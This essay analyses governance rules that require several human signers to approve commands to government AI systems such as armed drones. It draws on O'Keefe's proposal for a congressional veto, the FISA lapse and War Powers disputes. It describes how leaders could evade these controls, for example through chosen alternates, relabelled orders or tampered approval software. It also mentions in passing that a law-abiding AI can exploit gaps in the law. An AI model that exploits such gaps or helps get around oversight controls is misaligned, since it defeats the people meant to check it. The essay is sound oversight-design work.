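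*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI safeguards fail, recommends stronger authorization "with fewer shared failure modes" as the possible consequences grow. Reviewers also need enough information and a practical ability to refuse. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) similarly argues that putting a person in the chain preserves human authority only if that person can reject what the AI proposes without disrupting the work. A signer whom the president can dismiss the same day has little practical ability to refuse.

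### What the veto costs

Three signers who agree to act together can hold up a command they don't object to until the government gives them something else. Oregon's Republicans won changes to bills this way, and a panel controlling urgent commands would have more leverage. The calculation above doesn't cover this case, because it treats failures to sign a lawful order as unrelated accidents.

Silence also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If a city loses power because an AI system never got permission to reroute electricity, each of three signers can say that the request arrived too late or lacked some detail. Officials who would not dare refuse such a request publicly may let it lapse.

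A leader can then use the deadlock as a reason to abolish the rule. Forethought expects less scrutiny during wars, pandemics and political instability, when heads of state might deploy AI quickly under emergency powers. It gives three reasons why safeguards could still survive. Other powerful people might resist their removal because they would lose influence. A leader would find it harder to justify removing safeguards that impose little burden. And some leaders may try to seize power only if it is easy. If a signature rule often blocked ordinary work, a leader could more easily justify removing it, and other powerful people would probably resist less, since even the leader's rivals would tire of it.

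### O'Keefe's proposal: Congress must say yes first

In May 2026 O'Keefe proposed giving the US Congress a veto over AI deployments. The company Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, and much of the debate was about which uses of AI the law should forbid. O'Keefe thinks Congress should settle many of those questions but can't foresee every choice in building and running a government AI system. Even an AI that follows the law can exploit gaps in it. Judging one finished system is easier than writing rules for all of them, just as senators find it easier to question a nominee than to define good character in a statute.

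The proposal would work like this:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", the areas of government where abuse of AI would be most dangerous. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. It bans AI in those areas unless a statute specifically allows it.
3. It exempts some systems in advance, such as narrow AI that is unlikely to displace many civil servants. It also exempts testing and development, so that agencies have something to propose.
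4. The president submits a detailed plan for a particular system, covering its technical design, test results, safeguards, users, permitted purposes and permitted changes.
5. The two branches negotiate, and Congress passes an ordinary law approving that deployment. The ban still applies to every other system.

Officials who knowingly broke the ban, and companies that knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would pay generously for prototypes so that companies would build them despite the risk of rejection. It could start with a small deployment and expand it later. For the riskiest systems, it could make approval expire after a set time, or cancel it if the agency ignored a safeguard.

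O'Keefe's main example is a system that combines purchased data, security camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications to find crimes and recommend prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of unnoticed crimes. A malicious government could use it against its opponents and ignore its allies' crimes, and the opponents would struggle to prove in court that the government had singled them out.

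Today, opponents of such a system would have to pass a law against it, which the president could veto. Under O'Keefe's proposal, the president would need Congress to approve the system, and the ban would stay in place if Congress did nothing. Senate rules require three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, to end debate on most bills, so 41 senators could block most approvals by voting no or staying away.

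### Does O'Keefe answer the gridlock objection?

O'Keefe acknowledges that Congress is unpopular, polarized and often deadlocked, and that giving it complex technical decisions could badly damage the government's ability to do its job.

He replies that automating the executive branch without more aggressive oversight would almost certainly be disastrous, so Congress has to provide that oversight. He points out that early Congresses decided how many troops the army had and what they ate each day, and that Congress is still closely involved in big defence purchases. He would also create a Congressional AI Research Office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and some shared staff, to examine proposed systems independently of the agencies that want to use them. There is a precedent in the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972. Transformer's *How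 to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* recounts that it advised lawmakers for more than two decades.

This answers the worry that Congress wouldn't understand what it was approving, but not the worry about gridlock, because two parties can understand a system equally well and still refuse each other a vote. O'Keefe concedes that the new resources are "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber".

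Other parts of his proposal do more to limit the damage. The exemptions keep many decisions away from Congress, and many agencies could escape the ban entirely. While the ban lasts, human investigators and prosecutors continue to do the work, so gridlock delays an improvement without closing a service. Relying on human staff is tolerable now, but it would become less so if agencies had already let them go, or if criminals and foreign governments were using AI that human officials could not keep up with.

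A deployment approved without an expiry date creates the opposite problem. If Congress later wants to withdraw it, the president can veto the withdrawal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Just over a third of one chamber could then keep the system running. With an expiry date, the president has to win approval again to continue the deployment, but every faction also gets another chance to demand something in return for its votes.

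Approving a deployment is also different from approving each command. If Congress allowed the army to use AI-controlled drones at home, it would have approved the fleet, its safeguards and perhaps a list of purposes. Nobody else would then have to agree when an officer ordered the drones to surround an opposition party's headquarters. O'Keefe's proposal allows for conditions on who may operate a system, so Congress could make a signature rule one of them. Signers might have only minutes to review a command, far less than the months Congress could spend on the deployment.

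Congress has considered a narrower safeguard for lethal force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, June 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over the use of such force. A single person with that authority could still misuse it.

### Seven signers, four cases

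Suppose the 5-of-7 rule covers commands to a government's most dangerous AI systems. Whether a block does good depends heavily on the default outcome.

Suppose a president unlawfully orders armed drones to surround parliament before a vote. Four signers are loyal to the president, and three think the order is illegal. If the three withhold their signatures, the drones stay on the ground because four signatures are too few to launch them. But if the law lets the president launch drones immediately and requires five signatures to recall them, the four loyal signers can keep the drones in the air by withholding theirs.

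In an emergency, the same default can harm the public. Suppose hostile drones are ten minutes from a power station, and an AI system can coordinate the interceptors. One signer is in surgery and another is on a plane, so all five of the others must sign, and any one of them could leave the station undefended by holding out for more evidence. If the legislature has already approved the interception of incoming weapons, and the signers can only call it off, the interception goes ahead even when signers don't respond.

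When an AI system's approval comes up for renewal, the side that favours the default outcome holds the veto. A system that has spent a year choosing which shipping containers customs officers search might, for example, have an approval that expires tonight. If it stops unless five of its seven signers renew it, any three can shut it down by withholding their signatures. If ending it takes five signatures instead, three can keep it running against the wishes of the other four.

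In the last case, three signers refuse to sign anything until the government abandons a plan to close a military base. If commands fail without their signatures, the boycott blocks every command, and the three have the most power when the public is in the most danger. If commands go ahead without their signatures, the boycott has no effect, but an honest signer can't stop a command by refusing to sign it either.

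| Case | If silence stops the command or system | If silence lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful domestic deployment | Three signers prevent the abuse | The abuse goes ahead |
| Urgent lawful defence | The attack may get through | The defence works |
| Renewal of a running system | Three signers can shut it down | Three signers can keep it running |
| Boycott over an unrelated dispute | Three signers can block everything | The boycott fails |

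Congress faced something like the last two cases in June 2026. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and Congress has to renew it periodically. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that lawmakers seemed to be moving towards a three-year extension when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew the law while Pulte was the president's choice, and it lapsed for the first time.

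In *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, DiMolfetta (2026) treated Pulte's appointment as a separate battle. But the Democrats said they feared he would misuse the information that the law let agencies collect, which makes their refusal look less like an attempt to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. A rule that forbade signers to withhold approval over unrelated disputes would need someone to decide whether disputes like this one were unrelated, and that person would effectively control the veto.

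The lapse changed little at first because a court authorizes the surveillance each year, and collection can continue until that authorization ends, even if the law has expired. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day. According to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, collection would have to stop on March 17, 2027. By November, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the law, while Senator Ron Wyden and others were holding out for reforms such as a warrant requirement.

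This grace period prevented an intelligence blackout and gave both sides nine months to bargain. It also let the collection continue during Pulte's brief time in charge, despite the Democrats' refusal. A grace period therefore suits the customs system much better than it suits drones surrounding a parliament. A government would do better to choose a default for each kind of command than one for all of them.

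### A rule that treats refusal and silence differently

Separate thresholds for approval and rejection, like those in He and Yu's system for AI agents, can make absence less powerful than open refusal. For example, a rule could let a command run if at least four of the seven signers approve it and fewer than three sign a refusal. Nobody has tested this rule.

| Approvals | Signed refusals | Silent | 5-of-7 signature rule | Combined rule |
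|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | Runs | Runs |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | Fails | Runs |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Fails | Runs |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | Fails | Fails |

Under the combined rule, three objectors can block a command, but absences alone block it only if at least four signers are missing. This rule and the 5-of-7 rule give different results only when exactly four signers approve and at least one of the others is silent. Even so, the combined rule greatly reduces failures caused by absence. If each signer independently has a one-in-ten chance of being out of reach, a command that all seven support fails about 2.6 percent of the time under the 5-of-7 rule and about 0.3 percent under the combined rule.

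The combined rule is less safe than the 5-of-7 rule when objectors stay silent. If four signers approve the drones around parliament, three signed refusals keep them on the ground. But if one of the three objectors is too frightened to sign a refusal, the drones take off. Under the 5-of-7 rule, that objector could have stopped them by ignoring the request.

The rule also needs a deadline, so that objectors have time to refuse and signers who don't respond can't hold up a request indefinitely. Once five signers approve, at most two can refuse, so the command can run immediately. The software has to wait for the deadline only when exactly four have approved. A limit on resubmission would keep an officer from sending the same order every hour until an objector missed the deadline.

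Alternates can act for signers who are ill or have lost their connection. The government would name one for each signer in advance and give each a working key. An alternate could act only if the signer had sent nothing by an earlier deadline, so a signed refusal would prevent the alternate from acting. If the signer then answered before the final deadline, that answer would replace the alternate's, so an alternate's approval could not count towards the five that let a command run early. An independent alternate can also protect against abuse by supplying the third refusal if someone locks one of three objectors out of the system.

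Requiring a short explanation with each refusal would make it harder to hide responsibility. The government would publish the explanation at once or, for secret operations, give it to a legislative committee. He and Yu keep every evaluator's decision and objections, so that a later reviewer can tell a clear approval from a contested one. Explanations would not stop the boycott over the military base, since three signers could still block everything by refusing openly. But those signers would have to give their reasons, and voters or the legislature could respond. Honest objectors would also have to identify themselves, which makes protection from dismissal more important.

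Expiring approvals keep old permission from authorizing a command after circumstances have changed. In He and Yu's prototype, permission for a destructive action typically lasts five minutes, and emergency permission lasts two. Approval for a customs system might last a year, with the renewal vote held several months before it expires and a gradual shutdown if the vote fails. Short approvals limit abuse, but they have to be renewed more often, which gives members more chances to boycott.

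Even with all four additions, the rule may be too slow for the attack on the power station. The emergency procedure proposed by He and Yu can change the approvals required, but it still limits the action's scope, records it and requires a review afterwards. A government could apply similar limits to interceptions it approves in advance.

### How a leader could get around the rule

Alternates are dangerous if the leader chooses them. Suppose two of the seven signers support the drones around parliament and the other five would refuse. The leader arrests three of those five, and their alternates approve the order. It now has five approvals and two refusals, so the drones take off at the final deadline. Without alternates, the order would have had only two approvals after the same arrests.

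In a similar case in 1973, US President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening. Forethought cites the episode as an example of officials refusing unethical instructions, but Nixon still secured the dismissal through the line of succession.

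Forethought suggests that the legislature might have to approve who is appointed to or removed from top positions in a single national AI project. The same rule could protect signers and their alternates. This protection would be weaker if the leader's party controlled the legislature, so courts or opposition parties might choose some of the seven signers.

If there are no alternates, or they are unreachable too, a leader who already has four supporters only needs to keep one of the three objectors away from the system. Requiring five approvals whenever a seat has sent no answer would prevent this. But three unreachable signers could then block a command again, and the combined rule would lose most of its advantage over the 5-of-7 rule.

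An officer could avoid the signers altogether by relabelling the command, for example by calling the operation at parliament a defence exercise or a test. O'Keefe warns that Congress would therefore have to define "testing and development" carefully. Recent disputes over the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, show how much can depend on the word "hostilities". FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, explains that, on paper, a president who notifies Congress that US forces have entered hostilities must end them within 60 days unless Congress authorizes them to continue.

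The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. On May 1, Trump told Congress in a letter that the hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire in April, so the War Powers Resolution's deadline for congressional approval did not apply. PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) noted that he also made clear in the letter that the war might be far from over. Just Security rejected his argument because US military operations were continuing, and Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* also rejected it. In June the Senate voted 50 to 48 to direct the president to withdraw US forces, but The Week's *Trump vs Congress* (2026) explained that this kind of resolution lacks the force of law. In July, the president notified Congress that military action had begun again, according to CBS News' *Military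 action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*. Under the deadline rule, the war should have ended if Congress did nothing, but in practice Congress had to act to end it.

According to FCNL, presidents of both parties have also treated attacks on the same enemy, sometimes only days apart, as separate events that each end before the 60 days are up. In 2025 the Justice Department made a different argument, telling Congress that the law did not cover strikes on suspected drug-smuggling boats (Euronews, 2025). An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* said that unmanned aircraft had carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. On that view, the law restrains a government less as it automates more of its use of force.

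A signature rule would be harder to avoid if it covered commands according to what the machines could do, regardless of how the order described the machines. Forethought recommends this approach for factories and robots that someone could quickly convert to military use. The control software could require signatures for any order that moved armed drones over the country's own cities, and could add up small orders to check whether they amounted to a large one. He and Yu's guarantees assume that nobody has tampered with the software that checks approvals. Any change to that software, or to the list of commands it covers, should therefore need at least as much support as the commands themselves.
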